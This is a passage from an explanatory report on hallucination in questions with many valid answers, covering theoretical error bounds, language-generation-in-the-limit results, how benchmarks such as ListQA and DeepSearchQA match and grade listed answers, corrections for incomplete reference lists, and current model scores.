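| Blind guesser | 95.8% | 50% | 0 | 95.1% |
| Model A | 0% | 43.75% | 87.5% | −4.9% |
| Model B | 10% | 0.5% | 0 | −3.8% |

The bound is nearly exact for the blind guesser. The guesser gives each country a probability of 1/192, just below the threshold of 1/184, so the classifier rejects every country and misclassifies the eight valid ones. The correction is necessary here because a blind guess has an 8 in 192 chance of being right.

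For Model B, the bound is below zero and therefore uninformative. Even without the correction, it would be only 1.1%, because the classifier misclassifies only two of the 184 errors, even though the model generates those two a tenth of the time. The theorem is most informative about facts that a model cannot tell from falsehoods at all, such as birthdays missing from its training data.

Model A avoids errors by being badly calibrated. It gives "Germany" a probability of 100%, compared with 12.5% in the training data, so δ is 87.5%. Under the theorem, a model can therefore be free of errors if it doesn't match the variety of its training data, or if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues' example of abstaining is a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know". They add that later training often makes models less calibrated, so the bound applies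 to pretrained models and not directly to finished chatbots.

The bound can never exceed 1 minus the correction term, so it is useless once there are as many valid responses as errors, which may be the case for the question about desert animals. With several prompts, the correction term combines the largest set of valid responses with the smallest set of errors, even if they belong to different prompts. Adding one very open question to a thousand questions about birthdays can therefore make the bound useless for the whole set. Applying the theorem to each kind of question separately avoids this problem.

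A related theorem by Kalai and colleagues gives a more concrete figure, but it covers only questions with one correct answer and has no direct counterpart for questions with several. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound also subtracts 2/min_c |E_c|, δ and a term for sample size, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This last term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million.

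### Can a model cover every valid answer without errors?

Model A always gives the same correct answer, while Model B gives varied answers, some of them wrong. An ideal model would give all eight neighbours and nothing else. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) began a branch of theory about when an algorithm can learn to do this from examples.

The setup is a game between an algorithm and an opponent. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. The algorithm has an infinite numbered list of candidate languages, and the opponent secretly picks one of them, K. The opponent then reveals the members of K one by one, in any order, as long as each appears eventually. After each example, the algorithm must produce a string that the opponent has not yet shown. Nobody tells the algorithm whether its output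 was right. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, everything it produces belongs to K.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm succeeds for every such list of candidates. The result was surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that identifying which language is K is usually impossible under the same rules.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives an example with integers. One candidate is the set of all integers. Each of the others starts at some integer and includes every integer above it. If the opponent shows 5, the algorithm can safely answer 6, because every candidate that contains 5 also contains 6. Its answers will always be valid if it keeps naming a number larger than any it has seen.

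Covering the whole set is harder. Suppose −3 is the smallest number shown so far. If K starts at −3, outputting −4 is an error. If K is all the integers, an algorithm that never goes below −3 misses infinitely many valid answers. The opponent can wait until the algorithm settles on −3 as the start, then show −4, wait again, and so on, so the algorithm has to keep revising its guess forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use this strategy to explain why identifying K is impossible in general.

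They call the two goals validity (producing only members of K) and breadth (representing the full range of K). Their algorithm gives up breadth. Early on, it draws on too large a set and makes errors. It then keeps shrinking that set to avoid errors, and may end up using only a small part of K. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, and Model A is an extreme case.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether every valid generator must give up breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for most interesting collections of languages, a large class of generators cannot have both validity and full breadth. The class includes any model that writes one word or word fragment at a time, as chatbots do. The two cannot be combined because a generator with both would produce exactly the members of K. One could then use it to work out which candidate is K, which Gold and Angluin had shown to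 be impossible. In a follow-up, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the result to all generators, showing that full breadth without errors is possible exactly when K can be identified. Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of valid strings makes the task easier, but it remains impossible even for the regular languages, which are far simpler than human ones.

These results apply when an algorithm must produce nearly everything in K. A fixed fraction is easier to guarantee. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proposed putting the strings in a fixed order and measuring what share of the first *n* members of K the algorithm ever produces, as *n* grows. According to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), their first algorithm guaranteed at least one eighth without giving up eventual validity. Panigrahi and colleagues report that a later algorithm reached one half. No algorithm can guarantee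 more, because it gets no credit for strings that the opponent shows first, and the opponent can show half of them first.

Whether validity requires giving up breadth depends on how one measures breadth. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that the two are compatible when one measures breadth from the start of the ordering, but that validity can force local gaps in coverage. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (November 2026) still treats how broadly a valid algorithm can generate as the central question.

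Tolerating a few errors can also help. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) added deadlines. The algorithm gets credit for a string only if it produces it in time, and more plausible strings are due earlier. They found a collection for which no algorithm that eventually stops making errors can guarantee any coverage, whatever the deadlines. An algorithm that keeps making errors, but at a rate that shrinks towards zero, can still cover half of K if the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's rank. Errors help because an algorithm sometimes has to try strings it is unsure of, or it will reach too many valid ones late.

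Panigrahi and colleagues found that errors can be unavoidable if the collection of candidates is too large to put in a numbered list. For any error rate above zero, they constructed a collection for which that rate is the lowest any algorithm can guarantee. For one collection, an opponent can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

### What the theory leaves out

These theorems do not show that a real model must make errors to name all of Austria's neighbours. The theory requires infinite languages, because the algorithm must keep producing strings it has not seen. The Austria question has eight valid answers, and all of them appear many times in any large collection of text. A user is also happy with an answer the model has seen before. The trade-off matters more for open requests, such as requests for new research ideas, where a model has to go beyond its examples.

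Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their game to prompts, but the main result requires every candidate language to contain arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt. A question whose only valid continuations are eight country names does not meet this condition.

The game is also easier than real training in some ways. The correct language is always on the algorithm's list, every example is valid, and every valid string eventually appears, whereas real training data contain falsehoods and omit many truths. The guarantees hold only eventually, with no general limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm may never detect that it has stopped making errors.

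The impossibility results don't account for how likely an error is. In Kalavasis and colleagues' definition, a generator fails if it can produce even one invalid string, so Model B would still fail if it output "Croatia" only once in a billion attempts. The results therefore don't show how often a model must err to produce a given amount of variety. Kalavasis and colleagues list this as an open question in their first paper. Ganju and colleagues remark that the earlier theory's prediction of inevitable mode collapse perhaps matches the behavior of real models less and less.

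Real models also get feedback, which the game doesn't allow. After pretraining, developers use people's ratings and automatic checks to teach a model which outputs are bad. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the algorithm sees labelled examples of both valid and invalid strings, it can achieve both validity and full breadth for every list of candidates. In the whole-number game, if the opponent had to reveal that −4 is invalid, that would immediately establish that K starts at −3.

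## Matching answers to a reference list

Before counting correct, spurious and missing answers, a grader has to match the model's answers to entries on the reference list. A person can usually do this easily, but a benchmark needs a procedure that treats thousands of lists the same way. The choice of procedure can change the measured hallucination rate even when the model's answers stay the same.

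### What a grader has to decide

The same thing can have several names. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran instruct their judge model to accept "patriots" and "NE Patriots" for the New England Patriots, an American football team. They also instruct it to overlook misspelled names, such as "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung".

It is harder to decide how much detail an answer should contain. Under the same instructions, "San Francisco" is correct when the reference is "San Francisco, California". For a reference of 120k, 115k is correct because it rounds to the same figure, but 113k is not. The instructions' examples conflict on extra detail. "Malia Obama" with a birthday attached is correct, but the Patriots with a Super Bowl count attached is incorrect, because the judge cannot check the count against the reference. In practice the judge can be lenient. One model listed the Academy Awards won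 by *All Quiet on the Western Front* with unrequested details such as the cinematographer's name, and the judge still accepted all four correct awards.

In TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), human graders could grade a right answer "not exact" if it had something missing or extra (Voorhees, *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*). The ListQA judge can only mark such an answer correct or incorrect.

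The grader also needs a rule for duplicates, such as "Czechia" and "the Czech Republic" in the same list. The TREC graders credited only one answer from each group of equivalent answers. Precision was the number of distinct correct answers divided by the total number of answers given, so a repeat lowered precision as much as a false answer.

Order matters when an item's position is part of the claim. About 15% of ListQA's questions require a particular order. One asks for the first five numbers retired by the Houston Rockets, a basketball team, in order of the ceremonies. GPT-5.4 mini gave all five numbers but put only one in the right place, so its F1 was 1.00 ignoring order and 0.20 counting it. The ordered score compares the first answer with the first entry, the second with the second, and so on. This is harsh because one omission shifts every later answer, so a reply that left out the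 first number and gave the other four in the right order would score zero.

Some items have several parts. Another ListQA question asks for large sports venues that opened in California between 2017 and 2024, with the year, city, capacity, type and home teams of each. Claude Opus 4.6 named three of the five venues but gave only one of the two home teams for one of them. The judge marked the whole item wrong, leaving two correct answers out of three and an F1 of 0.50. Accepting the item would have raised F1 to 0.75. The strict rule is misleading for a hallucination rate here, because the model omitted a team but did not invent one. Scoring each part separately would avoid the problem.

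### How ListQA grades a list

Suppose a question asks which clubs' first teams the footballer Lionel Messi played for between 2004 and 2024. The reference list contains Barcelona, Paris Saint-Germain and Inter Miami. A model answers Inter Milan, Paris SG, Barcelona and Inter Miami. "Paris SG" is an alias for Paris Saint-Germain, but Inter Milan is a hallucination because Messi never played for that club.

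First, a program splits the model's list and the reference list into items, using the numbers at the start of the lines. The model therefore has to write a numbered list, and anything outside the list earns no credit. One model listed three undefeated college basketball teams correctly but put their tournament results in a sentence below the list, so the results counted as wrong.

The program then uses ROUGE-1 to measure the word overlap between every answer and every reference entry. ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both. For example, "Paris SG" has two words and "Paris Saint-Germain" has three if the hyphen separates words. They share one word, so the overlap is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4.

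| Model's answer | Barcelona | Paris Saint-Germain | Inter Miami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter Milan | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Paris SG | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Barcelona | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inter Miami | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Next, an algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap. Here it pairs the last three answers with their counterparts, for a total of 2.4, and leaves Inter Milan unmatched. A cruder program that went through the answers in order, pairing each with the best remaining entry, would pair Inter Milan with Inter Miami and leave the answer Inter Miami unmatched.

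A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, compares each answer with one reference entry at a time. It also sees the question, and returns "correct" or "incorrect" for each pair. Word overlap alone would not identify matches reliably. Inter Milan and Inter Miami are different clubs, yet their names overlap more than "Paris SG" and "Paris Saint-Germain", which refer to the same club. A long answer with the wrong year can also share nearly all its words with the right one.

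Finally, any unmatched answer counts as incorrect. The example therefore has three correct answers, one incorrect answer and none missing, which gives a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86.

The pairing step is mainly meant to save money. With *n* answers and *n* reference entries, checking every pair would take n² judge calls, or 100 for lists of ten. Pairing leaves at most *n* pairs to check, so ten calls are enough. Finding the best pairing takes on the order of n³ steps, but each step is simple arithmetic, while each judge call runs a large language model. ListQA has 9,045 questions with an average of 4.67 entries each. If a model gave as many answers as there were entries for each question, pairing would reduce judge calls from roughly 200,000 to about 42,000.

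If an answer shares no words with any reference entry, though, it gets no partner and never reaches the judge. If the model had written "PSG" instead of "Paris SG", the method would have counted a correct answer as both spurious and missing, and F1 would have fallen from 0.86 to 0.57. "Czechia" and "Czech Republic" have the same problem. One remedy that would take little extra computation is to give the judge each unmatched answer together with the unmatched reference entries.

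### How well the method agrees with people

To test the method, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had people grade 3,313 answers from 571 lists that three models wrote for about 200 questions. F1 scores based on the human grades had a correlation of 0.965 with scores based on the judge's grades.

The judge is slightly stricter than human graders, a difference that can exist even when their grades correlate closely. For GPT-5.4, average F1 was 0.328 by the judge's grades and 0.349 by the human ones. The corresponding averages were 0.150 and 0.164 for Qwen 3.5 122B, and 0.346 and 0.374 for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap was proportionally larger on questions whose items have several parts (0.160 and 0.185) than on simple lists (0.388 and 0.406).

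The judge model agreed with people on 92.8% of individual answers and disagreed on about 240. Accepting any pair with a word overlap of at least 0.5 gave 89.3% agreement, so the judge model removed about a third of the disagreements. Errors in both directions partly cancel out, so an average score can be more reliable than any single verdict. Someone who wants to know exactly which answers a model invented should still check the verdicts by hand.

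The human graders followed the same criteria as the judge, so the test shows that the judge applies the criteria much as people do, but not that the criteria are right. For example, if the criteria reject a sports venue because one home team is missing, the graders and the judge can agree perfectly even though the verdict is questionable.

The pairing step was correct for 3,303 of the 3,313 answers, or 99.7%. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also rescored two models on the whole benchmark using similarity in meaning instead of word overlap, and each model's average F1 changed by less than 0.002. Aliases with no words in common must therefore be rare in ListQA, where most items are names, dates, numbers or titles. They could be much more common in a benchmark about organisations that people usually call by their initials.

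Smaller judges gave similar results. Three versions of Qwen 3.5, with 27, 9 and 4 billion parameters, regraded all of Claude Opus 4.6's answers. On a typical question, their F1 scores differed from the default judge's by 0.022 to 0.024, and the overall average ranged from 0.345 to 0.362 across the four judges. The 27-billion-parameter version was the most lenient. The differences still exceed the gaps between some neighbouring models on the benchmark, so a fair ranking must use the same judge for every model.

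Rerunning the default judge five times changed a model's overall F1 by at most 0.0017, though 10% to 14% of questions received a different score in at least one run. Human graders are not perfectly consistent either. In TREC 2004, Voorhees found 15 pairs of submissions with identical sets of lists, which the graders had assessed separately. Only seven pairs received the same average F1, and the largest difference in average F1 was 0.006. In one pair, the graders scored seven of the 55 questions differently.

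### Grading the whole list in one call

Matching each item separately is more complicated than asking a judge whether the complete list is correct, but it catches errors the judge can miss. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report that whole-list verdicts correlate poorly with human ones, because a judge tends to accept the whole list when most of it looks plausible. Suppose a model names all eight of Austria's neighbours and adds Croatia. The error is easy to miss because most of the answer agrees with the reference and Croatia is also a country. A single verdict also cannot record that eight items are right and one is wrong. If each item needs its own match, Croatia is left without one, however good the rest of the list is.

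For their benchmark, DeepSearchQA, Gupta and colleagues grade whole lists without giving each a single verdict. They say the judge checks whether each answer means the same as any entry on the reference list, but their published prompt starts from the reference list instead. In one call, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the question, the full reference list and the complete reply. It marks each reference entry as found or not found, then lists any "excessive answers", which are answers not on the reference list. In the prompt's example, the judge finds Belgium and France and lists Italy as excessive.

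NVIDIA's *DeepSearchQA Evaluation for AI-Q Deep Researcher* scores this output by counting excessive answers as spurious and entries not found as missing. The example therefore has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1.

This checklist method takes one call per reply, however long the list, and doesn't require numbered items. It also handles "PSG" easily, since the judge sees all the entries and can use its own knowledge of the alias. It is weaker at measuring precision, because the judge has to find the spurious answers in the text itself, and any it misses are not counted. In ListQA, by contrast, every item in the numbered list counts as wrong unless it matches a reference answer. Gupta and colleagues do not report how often their judge agrees with people, so the size of this risk is unknown.

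Evaluation software can also change the scores. NVIDIA uses GPT-4o instead of Gemini as its default judge. EvalScope, a program that reimplements the grading protocol of Gupta and colleagues, excludes blank replies and unusable judge outputs from its averages and reports them separately. If an agent returned nothing on 10% of questions and averaged an F1 of 0.80 on the rest, its score would be 0.80 under this rule, but 0.72 if blank replies counted as zero.

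### Where the methods give different counts

The table compares the two methods on three replies to the Messi question. Each reply names the same three clubs and nothing false. The counts assume that both judges follow their instructions strictly.

| Reply | One-to-one matching (ListQA) | Checklist (DeepSearchQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona; FC Barcelona; Paris Saint-Germain; Inter Miami | 3 correct, 1 spurious, 0 missing | 3 correct, 0 spurious, 0 missing |
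| Barcelona and Paris Saint-Germain; Inter Miami | 1 correct, 1 spurious, 2 missing | 3 correct, 0 spurious, 0 missing |
| Barcelona; PSG; Inter Miami | 2 correct, 1 spurious, 1 missing | 3 correct, 0 spurious, 0 missing |

One-to-one matching gives these replies spurious shares of 25%, 50% and 33%, although none contains a hallucination.

In the first reply, only one of "Barcelona" and "FC Barcelona" can be matched to the entry they share, so the other counts as spurious. With the checklist, the judge ticks Barcelona once and does not count the repeat as excessive, provided the judge recognises the two names as the same club. Gupta and colleagues describe accepting each answer that matches any entry, which would give four correct answers out of a possible three unless the grader merged repeats first.

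The second reply puts two clubs in one item. One-to-one matching pairs the item with Paris Saint-Germain because that entry shares more words with it. The judge sees only that entry, so it cannot confirm Barcelona. Under ListQA's instructions, the judge must reject information it cannot check against the entry, so the item counts as wrong and both clubs count as missing. A more lenient judge would accept the item, but Barcelona would still count as missing. The checklist method checks the whole reply for each club, so it credits both.

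Human evaluations also needed a rule for answers that combine several items. In an earlier round of TREC, NIST's *QA List Evaluation* gave the example "China, Russia, Cuba agreed" and counted only the leftmost country. By 2004, TREC let a single passage earn credit for several facts when the question was an open-ended one about a subject. Voorhees notes that graders could not measure precision directly because they had no effective way to list everything a reply said. They used length instead, allowing 100 characters for each relevant fact and lowering the score of replies that exceeded the total allowance.

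One-to-one matching is reasonable when the test includes following a format, because the second reply did not give the user the list they asked for, with one club per line. For a hallucination rate, the grader should split combined items and merge repeats before pairing, then check every leftover answer against the full reference list. An answer that still matches nothing is either spurious or a valid answer that the benchmark's makers left out.

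## When the reference list is incomplete

A grader that relies on the reference list alone counts every valid answer missing from it as spurious.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 95 are valid. If the reference list contains 80% of those valid answers, the grader matches 76 answers and leaves 24 unmatched, 19 of which are valid. Measured precision is then 76% instead of 95%, and 24% of the answers appear to be hallucinated instead of 5%.

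Measured precision is true precision multiplied by coverage, the share of the model's valid answers that the list contains. With this list, even a model that never hallucinated would seem to hallucinate 20% of the time. The table adds two more imaginary models.

| Model | True precision | Coverage | Measured precision | True spurious share | Apparent spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 80% | 76% | 5% | 24% |
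| Second | 50% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Third | 85% | 95% | 81% | 15% | 19% |

Accurate models lose the most measured precision because they give more valid answers that could be missing from the list. The first model hallucinates a tenth as often as the second, but its measured rate is two-fifths of the second's. The third model gives well-known answers, which list makers seldom overlook. It therefore looks more reliable than the first, although its true share of spurious answers is three times as high.

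Measured recall is too high if the model knows mainly the famous answers on the list, and too low if the model knows many answers missing from it.

### How often "wrong" answers turn out to be right

To check the *QAMPARI* benchmark, one of its makers spent 12 minutes on each of 200 questions, looking for valid answers missing from the reference lists. The search found missing answers for 70% of the questions, with an average of 3.13 per question and a maximum of 16. The original lists averaged about 13 answers, so if these questions were typical, the lists contained at most 81% of the valid answers.

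With the longer lists, the measured precision of four systems rose by about five or six percentage points (from 34.6% to 40.6% in one case), and their ranking stayed the same. Recall rose by about three points for two systems and fell by about two for the others. Even the longer lists are incomplete, because a question such as "Who worked for Burton F.C.?" could take hours to answer fully.

In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) rechecked the reference lists for 100 questions about books and films. They concluded that at least a third of the apparent errors in an earlier study came from reference answers that were wrong or debatable. Some lists lacked valid answers, and others contained invalid ones. One question asked for NBC films about ideologies set in outer space, and the only reference answer was *Undercover with the KKK*, which they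 removed. An invalid entry like this penalises a model for correctly leaving it out.

Most other reviews of this kind used questions from benchmarks that expect short answers. The largest effects come from exact match, which accepts an answer only if its text is the same as a reference answer. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 models to 301 questions. People judged 493 of the unmatched answers correct. Under human judgment, the accuracy of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, rose from 12.6% to 71.4% without examples in its prompt and from 33.9% to 75.8% with them. With examples, it overtook every other model tested.

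About half of those 493 answers differed from the reference only in wording, which a judge model can usually handle. Another 20.6% came from list-style questions, such as one asking for an example of a government monopoly in the United States. "The United States Postal Service" is correct but was not on the list. GPT-4, acting as judge, still rejected 137 of the 493 answers, and more than a third of those were answers to list-style questions. When a correct answer is missing from the list, the judge must rely on its own knowledge.

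Other studies found the same two causes in different proportions:

- *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) reports that people accepted 961 of 1,200 responses, while exact match rejected 78% of those 961. Among 448 correct responses that shared few words with the reference, 61% were simply more elaborate and 11% answered open-ended questions in a way the reference did not cover.
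- In the *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021), raters judged 13% of unmatched answers definitely correct and 17% possibly correct. In a sample of 50 questions with definitely correct answers, 60% involved answers that meant the same as the reference.
- *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework* (2021) examined 25 "wrong" answers to *AmbigQA* questions. Thirteen were valid answers in different words, seven were valid answers missing from the reference, and only five were wrong.

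The last sample is small, but the study also suggests that incomplete lists can harm training. Its answer-checking program gave very low scores to some plainly valid answers, and the researchers suspect it learned to do this because its training data marked valid answers as wrong.

These percentages don't estimate how many reported hallucinations are false alarms today. With a modern judge model, the remaining false alarms come mainly from valid answers missing from the list, and how many there are depends on the benchmark.

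### Correcting the rate with a sample

Instead of completing the reference list, a tester can check a random sample of the unmatched answers. If M is the share of answers that matched and u is the share of the sampled unmatched answers that are valid, then

corrected precision = M + (1 − M)u.

In the opening example, M is 0.76. If the tester checks 100 unmatched answers from a larger test and finds 79 valid, corrected precision is 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.79, or 0.95. Sampling adds a margin of error of about two percentage points. That is small relative to precision, but it means the spurious share could be anywhere from 3% to 7%.

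The formula gives pooled precision. For an average per question, each sampled answer should count in inverse proportion to the length of its list.

Each model needs its own sample, because u can differ widely between models. The accuracies Kamalloo and colleagues report imply that 67% of InstructGPT's unmatched answers were correct when it was prompted without examples, compared with 24% for DPR, an older system that copies its answers from retrieved text. An average u would have been too low for InstructGPT and too high for DPR.

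The formula assumes that every matched answer is valid. If the list may contain false entries, the tester should sample matched answers too and multiply M by the share that are valid.

Some answers will remain debatable. Scales and colleagues put these in a separate category and ignored them when scoring. Another option is to report a range. If 70 of the 100 sampled answers are valid, 12 debatable and 18 false, corrected precision is between 92.8% and 95.7%.

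### Why the check must be independent

Suppose the model in the opening example checks its own 24 unmatched answers. It may accept the five false ones for the same reason it gave them. If it does, u would be 1 and corrected precision would be 100%.

Kamalloo and colleagues found some evidence of this problem. People rejected 86 of the answers InstructGPT gave without being shown examples, and 47 of those contained claims that the researchers could not trace to a source. When the models judged these 47 answers, InstructGPT accepted 30 and GPT-4 accepted 9. The difference is probably due in part to GPT-4 being a stronger model. But strength is unlikely to explain all of it, because BEM, a much smaller program trained to compare answers, accepted only 18.

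Using another company's model does not guarantee independence, because both models may have learned the same mistake from the same text. At the time of the EfficientQA competition, Wikipedia wrongly described Fort Hood as the most populous US military installation. A system and a team of human trivia experts both gave that answer, and a checker who looked only at Wikipedia would have accepted it.

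The checker should therefore consult evidence that the model did not rely on, such as an official register. It also helps to hide where each answer came from. Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators could use a search engine, but did not know which model had given an answer or whether it was on the reference list. Mixing in answers known to be false tests the checkers themselves. *QAMPARI* did this in 10% of the checks it gave to paid workers, and rejected workers who missed the false answers.

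### Pooling answers from many systems

Search-engine researchers face the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody can read a million documents to find every one relevant to a query. TREC's search evaluations use a method called pooling. The organisers merge the top results from the participating systems, often the first 100 from each, and people judge only the documents in this pool. Documents outside it count as irrelevant.

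Pooling puts systems that did not contribute to the pool at a disadvantage. Suppose a new system returns 50 papers on a subject and 45 are relevant, but ten of those 45 are papers that no pooled system found. Nobody has judged those ten, so they count as irrelevant, and the new system's measured precision is 70% instead of 90%. A pooled system with equally good results would score 90%, because people would have judged all its papers.

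Testers can correct the bias by judging the new system's unmatched answers, adding the valid ones to the list and rescoring every system. To estimate the bias in advance, they can remove the valid answers that only one pooled system found and rescore that system. The drop in its score shows roughly how much a similar new system would lose.

Researchers also pool answers to questions. Kamalloo and colleagues added every answer that people accepted to the reference list before rescoring their 12 models. Scales and colleagues judged the original reference answers together with those from the systems they tested, and any answer they did not rate counts as wrong. Their main systems all used two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, so the pool could lack answers that both versions tend to miss. The risk is smaller than on the open web because the valid answers had to come from a collection of 328 items.

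A pool of answers from varied systems finds more valid answers. In the EfficientQA competition, the two systems that agreed most were built from the same components. The pair that answered the most questions correctly between them came from different teams.

Pooling human answers has the same limitation. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) tests AI systems that review scientific papers, and finds that their comments scored lower in categories the human reviewers had not covered. Even a reference that merged the comments of all of a paper's human reviewers covered an average of only 9.23 of 23 categories.

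### Estimating the answers nobody has found

Checking unmatched answers corrects precision but not recall, because recall also depends on valid answers that both the model and the benchmark's makers may have missed. Recall measured against a pool of known answers is usually too high because the pool leaves out some valid ones.

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the missing part. Ecologists use it to count fish: they mark a first catch, release it and see what share of a second catch carries marks. Suppose one model finds 40 valid papers on a subject and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The first model found 20 of the second's 30 papers, so its estimated recall is two-thirds. If 40 papers are two-thirds of the valid set, the whole set has 60, or

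40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

The models found 50 different papers between them, which leaves an estimated ten that neither found.

The estimate requires a fixed valid set, correct matching, no false answers, and a second list that is a fair sample of the valid set regardless of what the first contains. Language models usually fail the last condition, because they are trained on similar text and tend to list the same famous items. Suppose a subject has 40 well-known papers, which each of two models finds 90% of the time, and 60 obscure ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each model will find about 42 papers, with about 33 in common. The formula then estimates 53 valid papers instead of 100, and a recall of 79% instead of 42%.

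False answers cause the opposite error. If each model in the first example also invented ten papers, none of them shared, and nobody removed them, the estimate would rise from 60 papers to 100.

A better second list comes from a source unlike a language model. For instance, a researcher could read randomly chosen issues of the relevant journals and find 30 papers on the subject. If the model named 12 of them, its estimated recall for papers in those journals is 40%, with a margin of error of about 18 points.

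The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next answer will be new, and it needs only repeated samples from one source. The chance is roughly the number of answers seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. Suppose a tester asks a model 20 times for a desert animal and gets "camel" eight times, "fennec fox" five times, "scorpion" three times, "addax" twice, and "jerboa" and "sidewinder" once each. Two answers appeared only once, so the next answer has about a 2 ÷ 20, or 10%, chance of being new.

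A related estimate, Chao1, gives a minimum for the number of different answers. It squares the number of answers seen exactly once, divides that by twice the number seen exactly twice, and adds the result to the number of different answers already seen. Here, six animals have been seen, two of them once and one of them twice, so the estimate is 6 + 2² ÷ (2 × 1), or eight animals.

There are far more than eight desert animals, but both estimates describe only the answers that the model tends to give. For example, the imaginary Model A always answers "Germany" when asked for a neighbour of Austria. None of its answers appears exactly once, so Good-Turing puts the chance of a new answer at zero, although seven valid answers are missing. The method can suggest when more sampling will produce few new answers, but it cannot measure how many valid answers the model leaves out.

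### Answers that change over time

A reference list that was complete when it was written can become incomplete as facts change. In 2022, NATO had 30 members. Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. If a benchmark still uses the 2022 list, it will count Finland and Sweden as hallucinations when a model correctly names all 32 members, and it will give a perfect score to a model whose knowledge is as outdated as the list.

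The problem is common. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran cite research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive questions in popular factual benchmarks had outdated reference answers.

The EfficientQA organisers told raters to assume that someone could have asked the question at any time since the web began, and to mark an answer "possibly correct" if it might have been right at some point. This avoids penalising models for answers that are more recent than the reference list, but it also accepts outdated answers.

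Benchmark makers can avoid much of the problem by putting dates in the question. *ListQA* asks which Flying Star Cafe locations opened from 2000 to 2024, instead of just asking for the locations, so a new branch in 2026 does not change the answer. *ListQA* also checked that all the answers were correct as of 31 December 2024.

Gupta and colleagues either fix the date in each *DeepSearchQA* question or refer to a source that should not change. One question asks for every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Naming the source also makes the reference list easier to complete, because the valid answers are the countries that meet the criteria in those data. But if the World Bank revises its 2023 figures, the answer may change. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that websites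 can alter or remove the information, and say the benchmark will need periodic manual review.

Dates do not protect against corrections to records of past events either. A list of medallists at the 2012 Olympics can change years later if a retest reveals doping.

### What the ListQA audit checked

Before *ListQA* was released, a second person checked every question and answer. These checks found missing items in 532 draft questions, and faulty drafts were corrected or discarded. To measure how many errors remained in the finished reference lists, *ListQA* then audited 481 questions from all eight subject categories, comparing each reference answer with the Wikipedia table it came from.

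The audit found errors in eight questions, or 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 3.2%. If that rate holds across the benchmark's 9,045 questions, about 150 would be faulty, with a range of roughly 70 to 290. Most of the errors came from ambiguous wording rather than false facts.

This low error rate shows only that the lists agree with their source tables. If a table omits a valid answer, the reference list can omit it too and still pass the audit. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge that they did not check completeness against other sources, and that a model would lose precision for giving a valid answer missing from the list. They argue that the specific dates and conditions in the questions reduce this risk, and publish a link to each source page so that others can correct the lists.

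*DeepSearchQA*'s checks were better suited to finding omissions. *DeepSearchQA* had three reviewers research each question without seeing the reference answer, then compared the results and resolved any differences. A reviewer who starts from the question can find a valid answer that the original source lacks. For *ListQA*, checking a random sample of the models' unmatched answers against other sources would show how many of their apparent hallucinations are valid answers that the tables left out.

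## How current models perform on questions with many answers

Current models make many mistakes when they list facts from memory. They do far better when they can search the web and the list is clearly defined, but they do poorly again when the request has no clear boundary, such as a request for the papers on a subject.

### Listing facts from memory

The 9,045 questions in *ListQA* cover subjects such as sport, film and politics. About 60% ask for a plain list, and the rest also ask for details of each item. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested 34 models without web access. The table gives F1, in per cent, for some of them. "Extended reasoning" means the model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

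| Model | Extended reasoning | All questions | Plain lists | Lists with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 60.7 | 67.7 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 56.4 | 63.7 | 45.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 37.9 | 46.2 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 36.5 | 44.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Yes | 36.2 | 45.0 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 35.0 | 42.1 | 24.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 34.6 | 43.0 | 22.4 |
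| GPT-5.4 mini | No | 27.0 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Ministral 3 3B | No | 3.3 | 5.1 | 0.5 |

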